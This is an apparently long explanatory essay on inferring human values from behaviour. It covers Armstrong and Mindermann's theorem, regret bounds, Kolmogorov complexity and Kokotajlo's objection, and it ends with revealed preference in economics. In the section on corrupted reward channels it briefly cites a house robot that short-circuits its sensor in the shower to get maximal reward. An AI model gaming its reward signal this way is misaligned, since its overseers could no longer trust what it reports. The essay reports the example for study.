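People who would want a value snapshot are worried about change, so they might hope to compare behaviour before and after powerful AI arrives. Armstrong describes an agent so simple that its whole program is known. It presses one of two buttons over and over, and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch.

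There are at least three natural accounts of what this agent wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted to press the second button all along, in which case the switch frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure, and the agent acts rationally throughout.

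Armstrong and Mindermann give a human example in an appendix. A person's complete policy includes how she behaves in ordinary conditions and how she behaves after some influence, such as advertising, propaganda or drugs. One way to pair values with this policy is to treat her as rational throughout, with values that differ between the two conditions. Another is to assume that her values stay the same and the influence overrides her ability to pursue them. They propose that an action overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret.

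That definition could help readers of a snapshot separate damage from a change of mind, but it needs the reward function as an input. Suppose a later generation spends ten hours a day in a game that earlier people would have found dull. A perfect record of both generations fits the view that the game captured the later one, but also the view that the earlier one never had anything so good to play. By the same definition, a machine that declines to make an imperfect person fully rational also overrides her, since there is no natural baseline to compare with. The paper says it has not captured ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination, which are probably what most people have in mind when they object to manipulation.

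### How badly a helper could go wrong

Not knowing someone's values would matter less if a cautious helper could find a policy that did fairly well under any values the person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that limits how far this is possible from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied machines that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If every kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for showers or the one for baking cakes. In the human version, an unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, and behaviour is the distorted signal of what someone wants.

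The theorem is that for any policy π the helper might follow,

max over *R* of regret(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of regret(π′, *R*).

Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof matches each reward function with its reverse. If a policy has value *V* under *R*, it has value −*V* under −*R*. Its regret under *R* is the best achievable value minus *V*. Its regret under −*R* is *V* minus the worst achievable value under *R*. Adding the two makes *V* disappear:

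regret under *R* + regret under −*R* = best value under *R* − worst value under *R*.

The two regrets have the same sum for every policy, so whatever a helper gains under one reward function, it loses under the other. At least one of the regrets must be half that sum or more. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap between best and worst gives the theorem.

The bound is easy to check with two options. One is worth 1 and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. Picking the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the highest possible. A helper who flips a coin gets 0 on average, so the average regret is 1 whichever option is better, half the maximum. Every other policy has a higher average regret in its worse case. A helper who copied the phone's owner by choosing scrolling 70 per cent of the time would have an average regret of 0.6 if scrolling were the better option, but 1.4 if sleep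 were.

A helper who commits fully to one option risks the maximum regret of 2. A machine that infers one reward function and pursues it does not hedge either, which is probably why Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction warns of "near-maximal" regret when the theorem guarantees only half the maximum.

The bound covers the worst case and doesn't give its probability. A helper with good reason to think that sleep is the better option should choose sleep, and can expect to do much better than by flipping a coin. But that reason has to come from outside the record of behaviour.

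### Whether absurd planners do all the work

This result can seem trivial. Everitt and colleagues describe their own version as "not surprising", since allowing every possible error leaves effectively no connection between the signal and the true reward. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference saw little novelty in applying the theorem to human preferences and advised them to emphasise their separate argument about simplicity more.

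A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when stabbing oneself was also possible. The fully reversed reading implies that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, and the zero reward implies indifference, so this one choice seems enough to reject both. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but replied that vast numbers of others remain, and that anyone who ruled them all out with further examples would in effect be specifying the right answer by hand.

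The reader has a point, because we lose very little by excluding the craziest planners. But the sandwich is conclusive only for people who already assume that almost nobody wants to be stabbed. That assumption is certainly true, but it doesn't come from the record of the morning.

Another reader suggested a general rule that a planner should be much better than chance at getting what its reward function favours. Applied to the phone log, the rule excludes reversal and habit, as intended, but it also excludes present bias and false belief, the two explanations a doctor would probably think of first. If sleep is worth more to the phone's owner, she picks the better option on only 30 nights in 100, when chance would give 50. Only the taste for scrolling passes. The rule could instead be applied to her life as a whole, since people can be competent in general and still choose badly at eleven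 at night. Taste, present bias and false belief then all pass, and the observer is no closer to knowing whether she should sleep.

Pairing *any* values with *any* behaviour, as the theorem does, requires absurd planners, but the disagreement about the phone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give an even starker example, in which nobody makes a mistake. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens. Bob has been betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a large pot, and judge from his confidence that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and each is paired with a reasonable way of judging the odds.

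The log becomes informative about the phone owner's values if the observer narrows the range of planners. Suppose the observer assumes that she has accurate beliefs, that she more often picks whatever feels better at the time, and that her κ is at least 0.7. Since she usually scrolls, scrolling must be worth more than 0.7 times as much to her as sleep. This conclusion is only as reliable as the figure of 0.7.

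An easy theorem can also be worth stating if people ignore it. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers have largely assumed, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals values.

People seem to infer one another's values successfully every day, but they rely on assumptions to do so. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that anyone can predict that other people would not want a global catastrophe, even one that nobody has ever faced, because it would destroy so much that they are known to care about. This inference assumes instrumental rationality, meaning that people value whatever serves their other ends. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept the example, since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If humans often agree about what somebody wants, they must share assumptions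 that they did not learn from watching behaviour.

### Asking people what they want

Asking the phone's owner what she wants does not settle the question, because her answer is another action in another situation, and a planner that produces her scrolling can produce her words as well. Suppose she says in a survey that she wishes she slept more. If she has present bias, she probably means it. If she simply likes scrolling, she may have given the answer that sounds respectable. If she has a false belief about sleep, she might instead have said, sincerely but wrongly, that early nights do nothing for her.

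Armstrong compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which listeners should not take as a literal report of what the politician thinks. He imagines giving an algorithm human fiction, Wikipedia and all the papers in psychology along with the behaviour. One of the simplest explanations would still be that people are always rational and that everything they wrote was a "speech act", something they did for a purpose. The algorithm could then treat a paper on overconfidence as evidence only that somebody wrote it.

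His own example is a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would check that the quotation is genuine, consider what Herodotus had lived through, and ask how warfare and people's preferences have changed since. Each step relies on the reader's knowledge of how humans come to say such things. Readers of an old value snapshot would have to interpret every diary and interview in it the same way. If AI had changed people by then, these readers' sense of how humans express themselves might no longer fit the people in the record.

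Armstrong does not see this as a reason for general scepticism. He hopes that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for an algorithm to learn what the words mean, after which it could use everything else that people have written. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm makes mistakes wherever it has no labels. Either way, someone has to provide the labels or some other rule for deciding which testimony to trust.

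In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested separating bias from preference by comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their statements, so whatever differs between the two is likely to be bias, and whatever stays the same is likely to be preference. Martin expected this to reduce the number of assumptions needed, but not to zero. It would probably help with present bias, because the phone's owner would scroll at night and disapprove of it by day. It would not correct for false beliefs. Someone who thinks that sleep is nearly useless will both scroll and approve of scrolling, so the method would count her mistake as a preference.

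A behavioural record does not show what happens inside a person's head, and even that evidence would need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, either of which makes her call. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if she is likely to lose. Anyone who read the code could tell which Alice wanted the money, but only because the variables have helpful names. Brain activity has no such labels, so somebody would first have to work out which activity represents "chance of winning".

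### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that we cannot conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise connecting them. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

The comparison with the is-ought gap fits only some ways of understanding a reward function. Whether a woman prefers sleep to scrolling seems to be a fact about her. If it is, working out her preference from her behaviour means inferring one fact from others, as a doctor does when several diseases could cause a patient's symptoms. The doctor needs a better test rather than a moral premise. On this view, the theorem shows that behaviour alone can't identify her preference, but leaves open whether other kinds of evidence could.

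But there may be no fact about which division of a person into a planner and a reward function is correct. One reader told Armstrong that if a person was never built out of these two parts, then no such division is true, though some are more useful than others. The division then depends on what one counts as a mistake. In a well-known experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Better flavour raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and Armstrong has argued that the two effects are formally very close. Almost everyone calls the first a bias and the second a taste, because they think that flavour should matter to the price and that social security numbers should not. That is a judgement about how people ought to choose, and Hume's argument does apply to it.

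Hume's argument also applies to a later step, from what people value to what anyone should do about it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats descriptive facts about human behaviour as instructions for a machine, which it calls "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". This objection would stand even if someone found a way around the theorem. For example, a council that knew most residents preferred scrolling over sleeping would still have to decide whether to help them scroll more.

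## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Any values can be paired with any behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the record does not solve this problem. Scientists constantly rely on this principle, known as Occam's razor. Countless curves pass through ten points on a graph, but a physicist who sees the points lying in a row will draw a straight line. Machine learning researchers also tend to get around theorems like the one about planners by assuming that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove part of their case that the principle fails for human values and leave the rest as a conjecture, which has attracted most of the criticism.

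### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Suppose that for a million nights a woman alternates between scrolling on her phone one night and going to sleep the next. Her log has very low complexity, because a short program can print "scroll, sleep" half a million times. If she flipped a coin every night to decide instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the log could print it. If each night takes one bit, fewer than one in a thousand possible logs can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs.

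A *simplicity prior* gives each explanation a starting probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the explanation's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the probability. An explanation 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely, and one 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

No program can calculate K for every object. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof, a precise version of the paradox of "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than thirteen words". If such a program existed, someone could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a trillion bits. The search program would need only the calculator and the number one trillion, which takes about 40 bits to write down. It would therefore be much shorter than a trillion bits, yet it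 would output a string that no program so short can output. If the calculator were very long, a larger number would lead to the same contradiction. Readers of a record can look for short explanations, but they generally can't be sure that they have found the shortest.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching between any two given languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other, and *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* concludes that K is a property of the object itself, which is reasonable for very long objects. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and a change of language could reverse a difference of a few dozen bits between two explanations. They imagine a language in which the digit 0 stands for the correct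 pair of planner and reward function, while every other pair has an extremely long description. The simplest explanation in that language is correct only because the language's designer already knew the answer.

### Building the strange pairs from any good one

To exclude rigged languages, Armstrong and Mindermann list six operations that any reasonable language should be able to express in a short program.

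| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A planner | The same planner, with a reward of zero for everything |
| *f*₂ | A reward function | The same reward function, with the greedy planner |
| *f*₃ | A planner and a reward function | The policy they produce together |
| *f*₄ | A planner and a reward function | The same two, both negated |
| *f*₅ | A policy | The indifferent planner, which returns that policy whatever the reward |
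| *f*₆ | A policy | A reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else |

Chains of these operations can turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, which fit anybody's behaviour. Applying *f*₃, then *f*₅, then *f*₁ gives a person who acts out of pure habit and values nothing. Applying *f*₃, then *f*₆, then *f*₂ gives a person who wants only to do exactly what she does. Then applying *f*₄ makes her someone who always does what she least wants. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these chains, nor *f*₄ by itself, adds more than *c* bits to the complexity of any pair.

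Proposition 7 follows almost immediately. The chains turn the simplest pair that fits the behaviour into each of the degenerate pairs by adding at most *c* bits, so all three are within *c* bits of the minimum, however complicated the person is. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and *c* is 400, then the pair with pure habit and no values takes at most 1,000,400.

The proposition does not establish which pair is simplest. A program for the pure-habit pair could compute what the woman with the phone really values, calculate what she would do given her biases, and then output that behaviour as habit, with no values behind it. In that case, the program for the pure-habit pair contains the program for the correct pair, which is a little shorter.

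She scrolled on 70 of the 100 nights in her log, which gives a small example of how the archivist's instruction can go wrong. Suppose each number in an explanation takes 10 bits and the formulas take none. The habit explanation needs one number, her 70 per cent chance of scrolling. The present bias explanation needs three: the value of sleep relative to scrolling, the factor κ by which she shrinks that value, and her choice precision. Present bias is therefore 20 bits longer and starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Both explanations give a 70 per cent chance of scrolling every night, so no number of further nights like these would change the odds.

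Any discovery that makes her behaviour easier to compress also makes the degenerate pairs shorter. A psychologist would probably reply that the same κ also explains her unpaid bills and missed dentist's appointments, and so saves many times the 10 bits needed to specify it. That is a good reason to record more of her life, but the pure-habit pair can use κ too. "She acts just as a present-biased person who valued sleep would act, and she cares about nothing" predicts the bills and the appointments equally well, with a few more bits.

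### The cost of a minus sign

If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do their negatives. Proposition 8 compares a pair that people would endorse with its negative, and states that in a *c*-reasonable language the two pairs differ in complexity by at most *c* bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative.

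The conclusion is too strong if *c* is more than a few bits, because a simplicity prior turns small differences in length into large differences in probability. Suppose the reversed pair takes some extra bits to describe, and a helper must choose between options worth 1 and −1. If the helper trusts the plain pair but the reversed pair is true, its regret is 2.

| Extra bits for the reversed pair | Odds in favour of the plain pair | Helper's expected regret |
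|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.002 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.000002 |

With 10 extra bits, a reader who took the prior literally could be confident about the sign, although Armstrong and Mindermann would count the two pairs as comparable in complexity if *c* were 10. Their proof shows that the advantage can't grow. Armstrong had already proved in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the pairs differ by "two minus signs", and this difference is the same for an afternoon of behaviour as for a lifetime.

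Negation might also add no length. In most programming languages, code that picks the worst option is as long as code that picks the best, since only the comparison sign changes. A list of what someone dislikes need not be longer than a list of what she likes. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so whenever negation makes one pair longer, it makes its partner shorter. If the shortest description of a person's values calculates her discomfort and puts a minus sign in front, the reversed pair could be simpler. A simplicity prior may well separate a pair from its reversal, but it is not guaranteed to favour the right one. The assumption that people more often pursue what they want than what they don't want would settle the sign far more reliably.

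### Whether the right pair is complicated

The two propositions place the degenerate pairs close to the minimum, but the right pair could be there too. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that any reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about when people are being irrational, is well above the minimum. If such a pair were 1,000 bits longer than the pure-habit pair, the simplicity prior would favour the pure-habit pair by 2^1000 to 1.

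Armstrong and Mindermann rely on informal arguments for the conjecture. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair. Anyone who had such a definition could search for the pair directly and would hardly need Occam's razor.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how much a reasonable pair must specify. To account for anchoring, the bias behind the experiment on social security numbers, the planner must specify how strong the bias is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, who is more susceptible, and how large the effect is for a single person rather than a sample. Any pair also implies how much the person loses through her mistakes in every situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, where the loss is always 0 or always 1, but for a reasonable pair it is a vast table of numbers. They compare judging irrationality to social skills,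 which come easily to people and are very hard to program.

A complicated pair might still be easy to derive from the behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing it takes information that the behaviour does not contain. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways in a 1984 study by Joan Miller. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say they value. A particular division into values and mistakes would therefore depend partly on the culture, personality and recent experiences of whoever made it. Armstrong and Mindermann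 doubt that an observer could simply adopt the person's own view of her mistakes, since she might have given a different one on another day.

Their remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and others have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour. They call this indicative rather than a proof.

In the version they submitted to NeurIPS, they tried to be more formal. They assumed that a person's pattern of biases is complex even for someone who already knows her whole policy, and derived a theorem from that. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that the constant in the theorems might be large, in which case a huge number of other pairs could be as simple as the degenerate ones. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted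 that the assumption was plausible and raised the score. The published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

### An objection from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress, published a detailed objection in October 2019. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. But he thought Armstrong and Mindermann gave weak reasons for considering the right pair more complicated, and that similar reasons would rule out Occam's razor in physics.

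He compared the planner to the laws of nature and the reward function to the initial conditions of the universe. Laws and initial conditions together produce everything that happens, as a planner and a reward function together produce everything a person does. Physics has degenerate pairs too. In one, the universe begins as an empty void, under a law that everything in its actual history then takes place. In another, the initial conditions already contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Neither account need be much longer than the simplest one, since each can use the simplest one to generate the history.

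The true laws and conditions are complicated. They also contain information that the history does not, such as what would have happened if things had started differently, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. If these points showed that Occam's razor fails for human values, they would show that it fails in physics too. Kokotajlo allowed that the razor might fail in physics, but he expected that this argument would not impress most philosophers of science, including those who agreed with its conclusion.

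He then set out the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, a rival to Conjecture 9. Under this hypothesis, the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. A brain is a huge and messy network, so any program that reproduces its behaviour will be long. The anchoring example shows that the intended pair is complicated, but Occam's razor still favours it as long as it is simpler than its rivals. If the hypothesis is true, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a few extra steps. If those steps add 10 bits, a simplicity prior would favour the intended pair over each degenerate pair by about 1,000 to 1.

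Kokotajlo also argued that a pair need not be more complex than the policy just because it contains more information. Any program that generates a policy contains information that the policy lacks, such as the steps used to generate it. Yet the policy's Kolmogorov complexity is defined as the length of the shortest such program.

A standard rule for adding complexities helps to locate the disagreement. Any compatible pair determines the policy, so, up to a small error,

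K(pair) = K(policy) + K(pair | policy),

where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out the pair for someone who already knows the policy. Conjecture 9 requires this term to be large for the intended pair, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires it to be close to zero. The length of the list of human biases doesn't settle which is right, since the policy may already contain most of that list. The disagreements between cultures and between people are better evidence for the conjecture, because they suggest that someone who knew all of a person's behaviour would still have choices to make.

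Kokotajlo, who did not claim that the razor works, suspected that the simplest program for a person's behaviour would have many components and no clean division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and simplicity might not settle the question. He also described a stranger possible failure, in which a universe with very simple laws evolves beings who simulate ours and write out his policy in flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short program for his behaviour, but it would reveal nothing about his values.

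### How Armstrong replied

Armstrong agreed that the proof covers only the simplicity of the degenerate pairs and that the case for the conjecture is less formal. In his view, dividing a person into values and mistakes seems simple to humans because they have a theory of mind, a built-in ability to attribute wants and beliefs to others, and cannot easily turn it off. But nobody knows how to write that division as a short program.

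He thought two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, so those did not worry him. But other pairs, almost as bad, would remain, and he repeated his point about the sandwich, that excluding them all amounts to defining the right pair by hand.

Armstrong compared pairs to compressed files to explain why the right pair should be longer. One file unpacks into a single picture, the policy. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, very detailed one, which shows all of the person's biases. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because under his hypothesis the second picture can be generated from the first while adding almost nothing to the file's length. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get the biases from the policy, but he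 said that this claim needs evidence, and he took the fact that nobody has found such a way as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo seems right that the argument does not show that Occam's razor fails. But the archivist needs the razor to work, because her instruction is safe only if something like Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. He offered that hypothesis only as a possibility his opponents had not ruled out.

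Several readers thought that the comparison with physics fails for another reason. Physicists mostly want to predict what happens, and a degenerate division into laws and conditions predicts it as well as any other. Someone who only wanted to imitate people could likewise accept a degenerate planner. Kokotajlo answered that scientists must also answer hypothetical questions, such as whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. A law stating that the actual history takes place no matter what implies that nothing would have changed. One reader replied that a good predictor could handle this question without any such division if someone showed it a video of the codes being posted and asked what comes next.

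Another reader pointed out that the history of the universe shows the laws acting on many different states, since they apply at every moment. A person's behaviour shows her planner acting on only one reward function, her own, which no observer sees directly. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The regularities that physicists find give no support to a law that merely lists events, but nobody can test a planner by giving the same person different values and watching what she does.

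### Explanations that no data can separate

Armstrong returned to physics in a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angels make the theory less simple, so Occam's razor counts against it. But no observation will ever change the odds between the two theories, because they predict the same things. This is harmless in physics, since an engineer could use either theory. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict the same behaviour for ever, but an AI that acts on one may do something very different from an AI that acts on the other.

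One of the post's readers gave the example of a coffee drinker. An AI might infer that she would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only because she struggles to wake up. It might also infer that she wants heroin and is mistaken in not trying it, since she would act as if she wanted it once she had tried it. Each inference fits everything she does, given a suitable theory of her mistakes.

More recent work on AI training has reached similar results. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options without giving their full attention to what each is worth. The log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* are

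β × (value of *i* − value of *j*) + η,

where β is the attention that the person pays to the values, and η is a default pull towards one of the options. For the phone's owner, the log-odds of scrolling are 0.847. Suppose sleep is worth 2 more to her than scrolling and β is 0.5. A default of 1.847 in favour of the phone then fits exactly, because 0.5 × (−2) + 1.847 = 0.847. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that some set of defaults will fit any values and any levels of attention, and concludes that neither more data of the same kind nor a prior over rewards can recover by itself what people would prefer on reflection.

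A prior still gives odds between two explanations that fit the data equally well, but the data never change those odds. If a simplicity prior favours one explanation by 1,000 to 1, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however long the record is. Whether to believe them depends entirely on whether human values tend to be simple in the chosen language.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a paper about language models trained on a person's own writing, considers two worlds that produce the same archive but differ in which action is best for the person. Any method that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A method that always takes the simplest explanation gives the same answer in both, so if it is always right in one, it is always wrong in the other. The paper claims only that more of the same data can't make up for missing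 information, not that preferences are impossible to learn.

### Penalising slow explanations

Kokotajlo thought that a *speed prior*, which also penalises explanations that take a long time to compute, might be a better guide to a finite mind. It would count against his simulated universe with the flaming letters, which would take a very long time to run, and at first sight it also counts against the greedy pair. The greedy planner looks up the reward for every available action, and each time it must work out what the person would do to see whether the action matches. With 1,000 actions, it runs the whole policy 1,000 times to make one choice.

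In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann test two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. If the policy takes a million steps to compute, the greedy pair takes about a billion. The extra running time adds only about 10 bits under the first measure but nearly a billion under the second.

Their Proposition 10 is that neither measure solves the problem. The pure-habit pair runs the policy once and ignores the reward, so it is as fast as the policy. The greedy pair can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. A modified planner checks whether this code has the form "run the policy and give 1 for a match". If so, it runs the policy once and copies the result. Otherwise, it searches through the actions as usual. The modified planner makes the same choices as the greedy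 planner, and a similar trick works for the reversed pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. The part about the greedy pairs also assumes that planners can read code, though the part about the pure-habit pair does not. Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still be the best of all under a speed prior, and neither this proposition nor Proposition 7 rules that out.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced a reposted version of Armstrong's essay, thought the result suggested that *regularisation*, the usual way of discouraging needlessly complicated models in machine learning, would also fail. He cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity.

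### Simplicity together with other rules

Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair, as readers have suggested, doesn't help. A limit on the reward function would still allow the pure-habit pair, which has the simplest possible reward function, and a limit on the planner would still allow the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann respond with a hybrid that treats the person as acting from habit in some situations and greedily in the others, and that can divide the complexity between the two halves in any proportion, including equally.

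A reader of Armstrong made the more promising suggestion of looking for a simple reward function that the person's behaviour is very effective at achieving. The pure-habit pair fails this test because its reward function gives the person nothing to achieve. The greedy pair fails because its reward function is as complicated as the behaviour it explains. But the reader noticed that this test tends to favour simple by-products of what people do. For example, nearly everything people do increases entropy, so someone using the test might conclude that people want as much entropy as possible.

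Simplicity has a more modest use when an observer has decided how people choose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues for judging whether a system is an agent with goals or "just a device". The method gives simpler goals a higher starting probability, but it assumes a fixed planner that takes the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Because the planner is fixed, the method cannot offset a change in the goals with a change in the planner. If the phone's owner has a bias that the planner leaves out, the method may treat the bias as something she wants.

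## Revealed preference and its critics in economics

An archive of human behaviour would probably consist largely of purchases, clicks and vote counts, because shops, websites and governments already store these in bulk. Economists usually interpret such data using revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they prefer and so removes the need to search for the simplest planner. Critics in economics and philosophy have long doubted that this assumption is justified, and recent experiments on social media suggest that it matters a great deal.

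### Samuelson's idea and Afriat's theorem

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study consumers without making claims about their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. To be consistent, she must not buy the second on another day when she could have afforded the first.

Samuelson's condition compares baskets two at a time, so a shopper can pass the check for every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) study shoppers who pass only a pairwise check of this kind. They explain each pairwise choice with its own "local" utility function and warn that conclusions about such a shopper's welfare may not be very informative.

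In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what a finite list of purchases can show. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey his theorem and its many extensions. For each occasion *t*, the list gives the prices *p*ᵗ and the basket *x*ᵗ that the shopper bought, and *p*ᵗ·*x* is the cost of a basket *x* at those prices. Write

*x*ᵗ R *x*ˢ if *p*ᵗ·*x*ᵗ ≥ *p*ᵗ·*x*ˢ.

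This means that on occasion *t* she could have afforded what she bought on occasion *s*. Write P instead of R if the other basket was strictly cheaper. The forbidden kind of cycle is a chain

*x*¹ R *x*² R … R *x*ᴷ, with *x*ᴷ P *x*¹.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every basket, much as a reward function does for actions. It explains a list of purchases if the shopper never bought a basket when she could have afforded one with a higher number. Afriat proved that a list contains no forbidden cycle exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains it. Strictly increasing means that more is always better, and concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.

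It is easy to prove that a shopper who maximises utility, and for whom more is better, never produces such a cycle. Each R in the chain means that the basket on its left has at least as much utility as the one on its right, and the P means that it has strictly more, so a cycle would give the first basket more utility than itself. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If the choices contain no such cycle, some utility function in which more is better fits them all.

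Suppose a commuter spends £10 a week on bus tickets and coffee.

| Week | Price of a ticket | Price of a coffee | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 tickets, 4 coffees | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 tickets, 2 coffees | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and saved £2, so she reveals a strict preference for the first. In week 2 she reveals the opposite preference. Swapping the baskets would have got her the same six tickets and six coffees for £16 instead of £20. No utility function can explain both purchases if more is better.

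Afriat later suggested a way to measure how serious such a violation is. His method compares each basket only with those that cost less than some fraction of what she spent. With any fraction below 0.8, the other week's basket drops out of the comparison and the contradiction disappears, so her purchases are 80 per cent efficient. An economist might attribute a score of 99 per cent to carelessness, but the score measures only how close her purchases come to consistency, and someone with a perfect score could still be consistently wrong about what is good for them.

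### What passing the test shows

Suppose the commuter had instead bought 4 tickets and 3 coffees in week 1, and 3 tickets and 4 coffees in week 2. Each week, her basket costs £10 and the other would have cost £11. She could not have afforded the other basket in either week, so she passes the test.

Afriat's theorem also comes with a recipe for a utility function that explains her purchases. It needs a number *u*ᵗ for each basket and a positive multiplier μᵗ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks,

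*u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + μᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x*ˢ − *x*ᵗ).

The utility of any basket *x* is then the smallest value of *u*ᵗ + μᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x* − *x*ᵗ) over all the weeks. If both multipliers are 1, the condition requires only that *u*¹ and *u*² differ by no more than 1. An economist who sets *u*¹ to 0 and *u*² to 0.5 will conclude that she liked the second basket better, while one who swaps those values will conclude that she liked the first better. Both utility functions fit everything she bought, so even a shopper who passes the test hasn't revealed which basket she liked better.

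The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would explain any list of purchases, just as a reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour. More data doesn't remove the need for the assumption. Philip Reny extended the theorem to infinitely long lists in 2015, but even for these lists, the absence of cycles shows only that some increasing utility function fits.

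A shopper can pass the revealed-preference test for consistency without having any preferences. Suppose she spends half her money on tickets and half on coffee out of habit. Her purchases will never contain a cycle, because they match those of someone who wants to maximise the number of tickets multiplied by the number of coffees. Purchases based on a false belief can be just as consistent. Someone who thinks that a useless pill prevents colds may buy more when it is cheap and less when it is expensive.

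The revealed preference test is also easy to pass if a shopper's income keeps rising. If she could not have afforded each year's basket in any earlier year, her purchases may reveal that she prefers later baskets to earlier ones, but never the reverse, so her revealed preferences cannot form a cycle, however badly she chooses. Records from a long period of fast growth might therefore appear to show rational choice for reasons that have little to do with how people decide.

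### Manners and menus

The test also assumes that an option stays the same whatever else is available. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this assumption in 1993 with an example about manners. A dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. She therefore chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, which looks inconsistent. But she likes apples equally in both cases and thinks it rude to take the last one.

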